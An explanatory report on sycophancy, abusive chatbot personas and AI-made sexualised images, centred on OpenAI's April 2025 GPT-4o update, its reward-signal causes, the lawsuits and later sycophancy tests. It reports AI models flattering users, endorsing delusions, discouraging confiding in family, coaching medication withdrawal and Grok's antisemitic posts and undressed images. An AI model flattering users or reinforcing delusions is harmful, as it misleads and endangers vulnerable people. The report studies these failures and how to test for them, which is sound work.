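# How AI developers handle sycophancy, offensive personas and sexualised images before release

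## Which harms can be foreseen, and where a developer can stop them

Chatbots and image generators can hurt people while working much as their makers built them. Three such harms have caused public failures since 2025. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to say what pleases the user at the expense of what is true or good for them. It led OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model within days in April 2025. A persona is the character, tone and attitudes a chatbot shows across its replies, whether designed or accidental, and it can become abusive. In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot that answers users publicly on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages. Non-consensual intimate imagery means nude or sexualised images of a real person, including AI-made ones, that are made or shared without that person's consent. Users of Grok's image editor made such images from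 December 2025 on. Grok's developer is xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026 and renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence that October.

### Who is hurt

Sycophancy harms the user. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that its update had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and it linked such behaviour to concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. If a user suspects his colleagues of plotting against him, a sycophantic model agrees, where a friend would ask questions. He may well enjoy the conversation, so measures of user satisfaction will tend to miss the harm.

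When a chatbot with an abusive persona posts from a public account, its posts reach people who never opened the app. They harm the group they insult and, in a looser sense, the public that reads them. The user who prompted the reply may have been provoking the bot for fun or may have asked an innocent question.

The person shown in a sexualised picture is not part of the conversation. She did not request the picture, cannot rate it and may learn of it only after it has spread around her school or office. The user can rate it, but he has received what he asked for. If the picture shows a child, it is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), a category that many laws extend to AI-made images. If it shows an adult, an image-editing model cannot determine from the original photograph whether that person consented. Developers therefore need a cruder rule in place of one based on consent, such as refusing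 to undress anyone.

### What makes a harm predictable

A harm is predictable if the developer had notice of its kind before release, even if nobody could have known when it would happen or to whom. Earlier incidents can give that notice. Microsoft withdrew its Twitter chatbot Tay in March 2016, within a day of launch, after users had led it into racist posts, so developers since then have had notice that a social media bot can become abusive. Published research can also give notice. Researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, reported in 2023 that human raters sometimes prefer an agreeable wrong answer to a correct one, a finding relevant to every company that trains models on ratings. Sometimes the warning is internal. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while before the April update, and some expert testers thought the new version felt slightly off.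 Other harms are predictable without research because the feature has an obvious harmful use. For example, some people will try to use a tool that changes the clothes in any uploaded photograph to create nude images.

Developers accept most of this in their own procedures. xAI's risk framework, which took effect on 30 June, lists incident databases and literature reviews among the sources the company consults when it analyses a risk (xAI, 2026).

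It is harder to say how much warning is enough to act on. A tester's unease is real evidence, but an engineer cannot tell from it what to change. OpenAI also argues that no company can predict every issue, and that it discovers subtle changes in tone or style through real-world use. That defence is fair for a new quirk but weak for sycophancy, because the company's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the update went out.

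### From training to the public

Work on a model begins with its training data, the text and pictures it learns from. A developer can leave material out. An image model that has seen no nude photographs draws nudity badly. A developer can also add material, such as dialogues in which the assistant corrects a user's wrong date. OpenAI adds ideal responses written by people or existing models. Choosing data gives only imprecise control, because a large model recombines what it has learned, and leaving out everything risky also removes some medicine and art history.

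In reinforcement learning, the next stage, the model writes replies to a prompt, each reply gets a score, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers combine several reward signals, such as a user's thumbs-up or a mark for factual accuracy, and OpenAI stresses that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. As an example with invented numbers, let the total reward be R = w·t + (1 − w)·l, where t scores truth, l scores how much users like the reply, and w is the weight on truth. An honest reply has t = 0.9 and l = 0.4, and a flattering one has t = 0.2 and l = 0.9. The honest reply scores higher when w = 0.8 (0.80 to 0.34), but the flattering reply scores higher when w = 0.3 (0.69 to 0.55). The order flips at a weight of about 0.42, so a developer can encourage flattery without intending to, by adding a signal for what users like and letting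 the weight on other signals shrink.

The system prompt is a set of instructions the developer places before every conversation, such as a line telling a bank's assistant to stay out of party politics. Changing it requires no retraining, so it is the quickest way to fix a problem or to damage a persona. One new sentence can reach every user at once, perhaps without the tests a new model would get.

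A classifier is a separate model that labels a prompt or an output as allowed or not and can block it. An image service might run one over each finished picture and withhold those that show nudity. Classifiers work better on pictures than on flattery, because an image alone can be enough to show that a rule has been broken, whereas "trust your instincts" is good advice for one person and dangerous for another.

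Developers then test the model before users see it. In an offline evaluation, they run it on a fixed set of prompts. For example, they might give it five hundred messages that each contain a false belief and count how often it agrees. If the old version agreed 40 times and the new one agrees 90 times, that is a regression, meaning the new version does worse than the one it replaces. These tests are easy to repeat, but they miss problems that the prompts don't cover. Red teaming finds some of those problems. Testers deliberately try to make the system misbehave, for example by pushing a comic persona into racial abuse. OpenAI also relies on spot checks, in which experienced staff talk to a new model and judge how it behaves. They can notice problems that nobody wrote a test for, but their impressions are easy to overrule when the test results are good.

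In an A/B test, the developer gives the new version to a small share of users, perhaps one in a hundred, and compares their reactions with those of the rest. OpenAI looks at thumbs up and down, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use. This is the least trustworthy control for sycophancy, offensive personas and sexualised images, because users who are flattered rate the flattery highly, the woman in an edited photograph is not in the sample, and the group that a persona insults is in it only by accident.

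None of these tests stops a release by itself. A test or concern is launch-blocking if the company holds the product back after a bad result until it resolves the problem. A developer might treat any CSAM in test outputs as launch-blocking, but a drop in a warmth score as something to look into next quarter. Developers usually report a major model's safety tests in a system card, which might include the share of harmful requests that the model refused. OpenAI publishes system cards for big launches, so a smaller update can reach users without one.

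In a staged release, the developer gives a product to staff, then to users in one country, and then to everyone, and can stop at any stage. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* uses the term "controlled deployment" for a release to a limited percentage of users, and gives A/B testing as an example.

Monitoring means watching the product after release, for instance by counting user complaints per day. In a risk framework dated 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) said that because Grok replies publicly on X, the company can observe the replies and find and fix risks faster. This is an advantage, but everyone else on X can see the replies as soon as xAI can. Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 were already public before xAI could react.

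The last control is rollback, which returns all users to the previous version. OpenAI took about 24 hours to roll back GPT-4o, and changed the system prompt the night before as a stopgap. Rollback works well against sycophancy, because the flattery ends once users are back on the old version, but it can't remove a picture that someone has already downloaded and passed on. Nearly all the protection against sexualised images therefore has to come before release, or at the latest from a classifier that acts before the user receives the file.

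### What the published risk frameworks cover

The large developers also publish frameworks that require them to add protections or hold a model back once it can do certain dangerous things. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with such a policy. The frameworks mostly leave out sycophancy and sexualised images because their subject is catastrophe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades these documents on 65 weighted criteria, defines them as policies for identifying, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks.

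The thresholds are high. The first entry in the table in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic explains "catastrophic" by reference to existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, severe harm includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. A chatbot that confirms delusions in a hundred thousand separate conversations may never cause a single incident of that size, however great the total harm.

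OpenAI and Meta also filter risks by criteria other than scale. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five conditions that a capability must meet before it counts under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on severe risks: the danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. Meta has four conditions, and a risk must meet all of them. A photograph altered to undress someone fails Meta's test because it isn't "catastrophic", a term Meta reserves for large-scale, devastating effects. The harm is plausible, and for the victim it may be impossible to undo. Whether it is "net new" is arguable, since people had long faked nudes with ordinary software, though this took more time and skill.

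The companies do not claim that risks outside these frameworks are harmless. Anthropic leaves other concerns to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, leaves them to Google's wider responsibility and safety practices, and Meta likewise points to its broader AI governance. There is a reasonable case for this division. Anthropic says it wants to keep its policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most rather than expand it to every obligation, and a document that covered both bioweapons and rudeness might handle neither well. But the division leaves everyday harms without a comparable public threshold.

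xAI's framework is the clearest exception. The 2025 and 2026 versions both include measuring a model's propensity for sycophancy, and the 2026 version adds training against it. But xAI classes sycophancy under loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct or shut down a system. A model that tells its overseers what they want to hear is harder to supervise. This differs from the risk that a model tells a lonely user his family is against him, although one test might cover both. Six months after the trouble with Grok's editor began, xAI does not include sexualised images in its four named risk areas, although it reserves the right to assess other risks.

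Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI also include harmful manipulation, which sounds close to sycophancy. Google DeepMind's threshold is a model that can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, with additional harm at severe scale. The company calls this threshold exploratory, but its testing is further along than that word suggests. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a trial that recorded participants' attitudes, randomly assigned them to a non-AI baseline or one of two kinds of AI steering, and then measured their attitudes again. The same design could presumably show how flattery affects a false belief. OpenAI's category centres on influence operations and election interference, and the company thinks monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing before it.

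OpenAI had already moved in this direction with *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, in which it planned to handle persuasion risks through the Model Spec, limits on political use and investigations of misuse. The revised framework is dated 15 April 2025, nine days before the sycophantic GPT-4o update began reaching users. The Model Spec covers everyday behaviour, but it describes a goal and does not by itself block or delay a release. When OpenAI reorganised the spec around five values on 29 October 2026, it said its current models did not yet fully reflect the new text, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Meta has promised more in the framework it published on 8 April 2026, where it commits to writing a model spec that covers honesty and refusals, testing how well each model adheres to it, and publishing the results in its preparedness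 reports.

A further change may come from OpenAI, which said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, described in May as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) ties the rewrite to another catastrophic risk, a model that had come close to a critical level of cyber capability.

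Flattery, abusive personas and sexualised pictures go mostly through ordinary product review, the checks a company runs on any launch. Meta says it requires such a review for new launches across the company. Outsiders usually learn less about these checks than about the tests for bioweapons risks, and the checks can be looser. OpenAI conceded in May 2025 that it had reviewed general model behaviour less robustly and less formally than the safety risks it tracks. It also said that the safety tests that could block a launch had dealt mostly with malicious users, and it promised to block launches over personality and other behavioural faults as well.

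## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made that promise on 2 May 2025, a week after it finished rolling out a noticeably more flattering version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT's users. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post about the update. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance.

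### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI rolled out the update between Thursday 24 April and Friday 25 April. That Friday Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users began complaining at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a cafe serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which recounts the exchange, is the fullest account of the update from outside the company. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the article.

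OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday 28 April it began rolling back the update, over about a day to keep the service stable.

OpenAI fixed the problem quickly but incompletely, by restoring the previous version, a late-March update that staff called GG. Altman conceded on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of the updates he meant. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. It told users that they now had a model with more balanced behaviour, which was true compared with the update it had just withdrawn.

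### What each review step showed

OpenAI's engineers built many candidates for the April update, each with a slightly different training recipe, and kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. The version they released was called HH internally.

HH did well in the offline evaluations, which covered maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI wrote that even the tests of behaviour "generally looked good". The safety evaluations focused mostly on malicious users, but also included questions about suicide and health. They could miss sycophancy towards a man who asks for an honest view of his business plan, because he is not malicious and may mention nothing that looks like a crisis. OpenAI reserved red teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new features.

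In the A/B test, users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back the next day, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who oversaw the update, cared a great deal about how many users returned. But the test added less evidence than it seemed to, because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had used to train the model. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would pass such a test because of that flattery.

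Only the spot checks, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", gave a warning, and accounts differ on how clear it was. OpenAI wrote that hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Some were more worried about a change in tone and style, and some felt that the behaviour was slightly off. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told The New York Times that the team had found HH off. The New York Times reported that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees added that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. In that case, the staff who had recognised the sycophancy failed to bring it to the attention of whoever made the release decision.

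No test in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy. The company had researchers working on emotional reliance and on mirroring, in which a model copies the user's attitudes, but it had not included their work in its pre-launch checks. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

OpenAI had good test results but some uneasy expert testers, and it released the model because users in the trial liked it. It has since said this was the wrong decision, without naming who made it. The decision was understandable, since somebody probably dislikes the tone of every update and a company that stopped for each complaint would release very little. But nobody urgently needed a new personality for ChatGPT, and a few days' delay would have been enough to ask the testers what bothered them and write prompts to check for it.

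### How approval became a reward

OpenAI attributes the update's sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial individually. The update introduced new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data, including an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably contributed because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

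Again with invented numbers, suppose a user asks for comments on a weak short story. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.3 on user feedback. A flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If v is the share of the total weight that goes to feedback, then

candid reply: R = 0.8(1 − v) + 0.3v = 0.8 − 0.5v

flattering reply: R = 0.5(1 − v) + 0.9v = 0.5 + 0.4v

The two are equal when 0.3 = 0.9v, so the flattering reply scores higher overall once feedback has more than one third of the weight, even though the primary reward is still 0.3 higher for the candid reply.

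Two changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. In the same example, if feedback carries 0.3 of the weight, just under the limit, the candid reply still wins by 0.65 to 0.62. If a separate change makes the primary reward count some flattery as helpfulness, the flattering reply might score 0.6 on it. The candid reply would still win by 0.8 to 0.6 without the feedback signal, but would lose by 0.65 to 0.69 with both changes. OpenAI often tests small adjustments one at a time before combining them, so it has to catch any fault of this kind when it tests the combined model.

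OpenAI had seen cases in which memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations, made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. A plausible explanation is that a record of someone's hopes and grievances gives the model more to agree with, even in a conversation where he hasn't mentioned them.

This explanation is credible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment. Neither of its posts gives the weights or reports an experiment retraining the model without the thumbs data. The posts also leave some doubt about how new the signal was. In the first, OpenAI said it already used thumbs data to teach its models and had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the second, it described the signal as new in the April update. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that day that he was surprised OpenAI seemed to be using the data this way for the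 first time, after collecting it for a couple of years.

### Why OpenAI could have expected it

Eighteen months before the update, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* why approval is a risky reward. They tested five assistants, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and all five were sycophantic. The assistants praised an argument or a poem more warmly if users said they liked it or had written it. Many abandoned correct answers when the user doubted them, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest fall in Meta's Llama 2 and the smallest in GPT-4.

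The researchers then looked for the cause in the human ratings that developers train on. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's data, in which people had marked the one they preferred, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful or empathetic the replies were. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature counted:

p(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ αᵢφᵢ)

Here φᵢ is +1 if reply A shows feature i more strongly, −1 if reply B does and 0 if they show it equally, αᵢ is the feature's weight, and σ converts the sum into a probability. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices outside its training data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which reply was chosen. No single feature changed the probability by more than about 6%, but reinforcement learning applies small effects like this many times over. Truthfulness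 also made a reply more likely to be chosen, which is why training on ratings doesn't simply produce a model that states falsehoods.

A further experiment tested Claude 2's preference model, which scored replies in training as a stand-in for human raters, on 266 common misconceptions. The model scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the user's error above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that also explained the mistake usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still won 45% of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. Those raters did not hold the mistaken beliefs, whereas ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from the user being flattered, so the bias in OpenAI's signal may well have been larger.

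Sharma and colleagues found mixed evidence that such training increases sycophancy. Two forms of it rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but two forms fell when the researchers used the preference model only to pick the best of several replies. The model was also somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured 13 open models at different stages of training. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent after the first training on text, but it was present in every model that had gone through the later stages, when developers turn a text predictor into an assistant.

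OpenAI (2025) had also prohibited this behaviour in the Model Spec it published on 11 April, two weeks before the update. In a section headed "Don't be sycophantic", OpenAI wrote that the assistant should act as "a firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise". In one example, a user wants an opinion on his haiku, and a reply that admires the poem without mentioning that it breaks the 5-7-5 pattern counts as a violation. The rule was already in the February 2025 version, from which The Decoder had quoted the same wording.

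Other warnings came from users. In March 2025 Altman and other executives received a series of odd emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress, so the company could not tell how common such cases were. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had tested the company's technology around 2020, when lonely people were using it through a companion app called Replika. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

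Without a test, OpenAI could not know how far this set of changes had shifted the model. Sharma and colleagues had publicly released the code and data for one, though it might not have been enough. Their measure of biased feedback compares the assistant's warmth when the user likes a text with its warmth when the user dislikes it, so a model that praised everything effusively could score quite well. But a worse score than the previous model's on any of the tasks would have given the uneasy testers a number to weigh against the A/B result.

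### What OpenAI promised

The two posts contain a long list of commitments. The main ones were these:

- OpenAI would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and faults of personality as launch-blocking. It would do so on the strength of proxy measurements or testers' impressions, even if the A/B test looked good.
- It would add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests more generally.
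- Spot checks and interactive testing would count for more in the final decision.
- Some updates would go first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase.
- OpenAI would check more thoroughly whether its models follow the Model Spec.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.
- It would revise its use of feedback so that long-term satisfaction counted heavily, and let users choose among several default personalities.

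The first commitment matters most, because under that rule OpenAI could have stopped the April update with the evidence it already had. It is also vague, because OpenAI did not say how many uneasy testers it takes to block a launch or who may overrule them. OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 would test the commitment.

The plan to reward long-term satisfaction deals with only part of the problem. A user praised for a bad business plan will be less satisfied once the business fails, and a late enough measurement would show this. But someone who has come to depend on a chatbot's approval may stay satisfied for months. Letting users choose a personality has a similar weakness, since the people most at risk from flattery may be the ones who choose a flattering personality. The day before OpenAI's longer post, Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made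 ChatGPT a suck-up* that experts saw no easy fix.

### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, filed the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI to draw wide attention. He had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March and took his own life in April. The chatbot periodically suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from confiding in his family. After the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

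More families then sued OpenAI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises a November 2025 motion covering eight suits, five of them over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court ordered that twelve cases be coordinated. By October at least 13 suits alleged harm from GPT-4o, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Digital Trends. The coordinated proceeding includes more suits than that, but not all of the newer claims concern GPT-4o. On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly for claiming that its products were safe. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company sought to manipulate users and make them dependent.

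In complaints from November 2025, several plaintiffs allege that Altman ordered GPT-4o released on 13 May 2024 after learning that Google planned to present its Gemini model the next day, and that this cut months of planned safety testing to a single week. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* reports these claims, including one that OpenAI's preparedness team later admitted that the process had been "squeezed". The claims concern the original launch in May 2024. The April 2025 update went through the usual steps and failed because of what those steps measured, so haste isn't needed to explain it.

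Most of the alleged harm also falls outside the few days when HH was live. Raine had begun those conversations the month before. Sam Nelson was a student whose parents blame ChatGPT's advice on drugs for his fatal overdose, and the exchange at the centre of their suit took place on 31 May 2025. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself that August. According to his estate, ChatGPT had confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. The suits are therefore about GPT-4o as a whole, including the version that OpenAI restored at the end of April.

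An OpenAI spokesperson said that Nelson had used an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical or mental health care. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that in the coordinated cases the company calls ChatGPT a "software based service". The label matters because product liability law traditionally covers products and not services. The plaintiffs answer that sycophancy is a design choice and therefore a product defect like any other.

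The parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, allege in a lawsuit that GPT-4o coached her off her medication before her death in February 2026. Their lawyers point out that OpenAI's Model Spec treats the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text as a firm rule but gives guidance on medical advice a lower authority, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. OpenAI also gave the April 2025 rule against sycophancy low authority, placing it at the "user" level, which lets developers and users customise the behaviour. A firmer rule would probably have made little difference to the April update, though, because HH flattered people who had not asked for flattery.

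The courts have not settled whether GPT-4o caused any of these deaths. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the Soelberg estate's suit, but only because it differed enough from a state case over the mother's death for both to continue, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Coordinating lawsuits does not decide their merits either. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, predicts that companies will contest duty, injury and causation.

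News reports cannot show whether ChatGPT caused users' mental health crises. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalised and three died. This proves that such cases exist, but it doesn't provide a rate to compare with that of similar people who never used a chatbot. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but unhappy people may use ChatGPT more. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That estimate used a sample taken after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default, and it cannot show whether the illness or the chatbot use came first. The conversations are better evidence because they can show whether a delusion was there from the start and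 how the model responded as it grew. Even with this evidence, a court has to judge what the person would have done without the model's replies.

### Retirement, and the users who objected

OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in August 2025. It was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking, and by OpenAI's own figures it cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds. Some users found it colder and felt they had lost a friend.

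Their complaint deserves some weight, because a warm reply each evening may be worth having for a person who lives alone, and the company had taken it away without asking. OpenAI employees had a similar dispute over Replika, with some thinking the companion app too risky and others arguing that adults should be free to use what they liked. But people who had come to depend on GPT-4o would be likely to complain anyway, so their complaint can't by itself show whether the model was good for them.

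Altman relented in mid-October, writing that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company offered a choice of personalities, including a "friendly" one. The same month, Turley told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. GPT-4o stayed available for some months after it stopped being the default. OpenAI removed it from the consumer app on 13 February 2026, the day after Wan is thought to have died.

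## How sycophancy is now tested

OpenAI had no sycophancy test in April 2025, but it had one when it released GPT-5 that August. Academic researchers and non-profits have since built their own tests. Most of these test whether a chatbot agrees with a user who is losing touch with reality, which is worse than undeserved praise.

### Prompts, graders and scores

In a sycophancy test, the model answers prompts that invite it to agree, a grader judges each reply, and the tester turns the judgements into a score.

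Good test prompts are hard to write because a model that endorses a false statement may not know that it is false. Testers can separate ignorance from sycophancy by asking each question twice, once neutrally and once with a user's mistaken opinion attached. In a hypothetical test, a model answers 170 of 200 neutral questions correctly, but only 130 when the user suggests a wrong answer. Its accuracy falls from 85% to 65%, and the testers can attribute the 20-point drop to sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues made this comparison in 2023. This method works only for questions with a right answer. If a user shares a poem or describes a quarrel with his sister, the grader has to judge whether he deserved the model's praise or support.

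The grader is usually another language model, because it can read thousands of replies cheaply. The tester gives it written criteria and asks for a label or a score. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which such graders overrated replies, missed failures that human experts caught, and were least reliable on the qualities most relevant to harm.

The simplest score is the share of replies that the grader labels sycophantic. Other testers rate each reply on a scale, say from 0 to 3, and take the average, which can hide a rare but severe failure. Ten replies average 0.3 if three are mildly flattering and score 1 each, or if one scores 3 and the rest score 0.

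Tests of single replies are easy to run, but delusions involving chatbots tend to develop over hundreds or thousands of exchanges. A model adapts to the text already in the conversation, including its own agreeable replies. Testers therefore also use long conversations, often with a second model playing the user. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* describes one such test by the researcher Sam Paech, in which Kimi K2, an open model, plays a trusting and easily influenced "seeker" in 30 conversations of 20 turns each. The Decoder reported that in 2025 GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 scored more than 86 points for safety, while a version of DeepSeek's R1 scored 22.4.

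A simulated user reacts to what the model writes, as a person would, so each model faces a slightly different conversation. A model that objects early may face an easier test later. Testers can instead give every model the same finished transcript, as if it had written the chatbot's replies, and compare what each writes next. The comparison is exact, but some of the models might never have reached that point on their own. Anthropic has described a similar method, called prefilling, in its safety evaluations.

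### OpenAI's two measurements of GPT-5

OpenAI conceded in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that changing a system prompt, its stopgap in April, affects a model's replies less than further training does. For GPT-5 it therefore changed the training. It took conversations representative of ChatGPT's traffic, scored the model's replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal to discourage flattery, which a reward signal had encouraged in April.

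OpenAI then measured the result in two ways. One was an offline evaluation using messages that resembled real traffic and could elicit a bad reply. GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. The fast version of GPT-5, which replaced it in ChatGPT, scored 0.052 (64% lower), and the slower reasoning version scored 0.040 (72% lower). OpenAI did not explain the units, so the scores show that GPT-5 did better but not how often it flattered users.

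For the second measurement, OpenAI drew a random sample of replies from early A/B tests on live traffic. It found that sycophancy was less common than with GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. It called these figures preliminary and did not give the underlying rates, so the 75% fall could be from 8% to 2% or from 0.8% to 0.2%.

The offline evaluation shows how a model responds to awkward messages, and a developer can run it before any user sees the model. The live measurement shows how often sycophancy occurs in real conversations, but it requires some users to be using the new version already. The company itself judged the replies for sycophancy, so the live measurement, unlike the A/B test of April 2025, did not depend on what users liked.

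The two results roughly agree, which makes it less likely that GPT-5 had merely learned to handle the prompts in the fixed set. They are weaker evidence that the grading is reliable. Training on a sycophancy score favours replies that the grader doesn't recognise as sycophantic, which may include subtler flattery. If OpenAI used the same grader, or a similar one, for training and testing, neither result would reveal that flattery. Ratings from people who had no part in the training would be a better check. OpenAI ran a human check for factual errors, in which people agreed with its grader 75% of the time, but it published no such figure for sycophancy.

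The fast version of GPT-5 was significantly worse than GPT-4o at avoiding threatening hate speech and exploitative sexual content. OpenAI's researchers read the sexual replies and judged them to be low-severity violations. The company released the model and promised to improve it in both categories.

### The October 2025 update

In August OpenAI wrote that emotional dependency and mental distress were hard to measure, partly because they seemed to be rare among users. On 3 October, after consulting more than 170 mental health experts, it updated ChatGPT's default model to better handle conversations involving either. By OpenAI's own count, the updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards.

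OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, published on 27 October 2025, compares the October version of GPT-5 with the 15 August version on two new sets of conversations. In one set, users show an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. In the other, they show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. A model grader checked each reply against OpenAI's policies. The share of replies that broke none of them rose from 50.7% to 97.6% in the conversations about attachment, and from 27.3% to 92.6% in those about delusions, psychosis or mania.

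OpenAI warned that these error rates do not represent average traffic, because it built the test sets around cases that its existing models handled badly. This probably also exaggerates the improvement, since the cases were selected for the older models' mistakes and not the new model's. But selection alone is unlikely to explain a change this large, and scores also rose on OpenAI's older self-harm tests, for instance from 0.874 to 0.933 where users expressed an intention to hurt themselves.

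OpenAI presented GPT-5 as far less sycophantic than GPT-4o, but the default version it released in August still failed most of these conversations. A model can evidently learn to stop overpraising a weak poem and still go along with a delusion. The new tests did not exist at the time, so they could not have delayed the release.

According to Digital Trends, OpenAI has since reported that its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. OpenAI ran these tests itself as well.

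### The same delusion put to five models

Nicholls and colleagues at the City University of New York and King's College London used the transcript method. One of them played Lee, a fictional man who was depressed and withdrawn, in a 116-turn conversation with ChatGPT. Lee came to believe that the world was a computer simulation. ChatGPT took the name Anima, claimed to be conscious and helped him keep a log of the evidence.

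The researchers then sent five models different versions of Lee's next message, with no earlier conversation, after the first 50 turns or after all 116. In one version he wanted to stop his psychiatric medication, and in another he wanted to cut off his family. Every model received twelve messages at all three lengths and four more only at the full length, for a total of 200 replies. Raters with psychology training scored each reply from 0 to 3 on ten qualities, without knowing which model had written it. Four of these qualities, including accepting the delusion and adding to it, made up a risk score. Four others, such as challenging the delusion or suggesting outside help, made up a safety score.

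| Model | Average risk (0–3) | Average safety (0–3) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |
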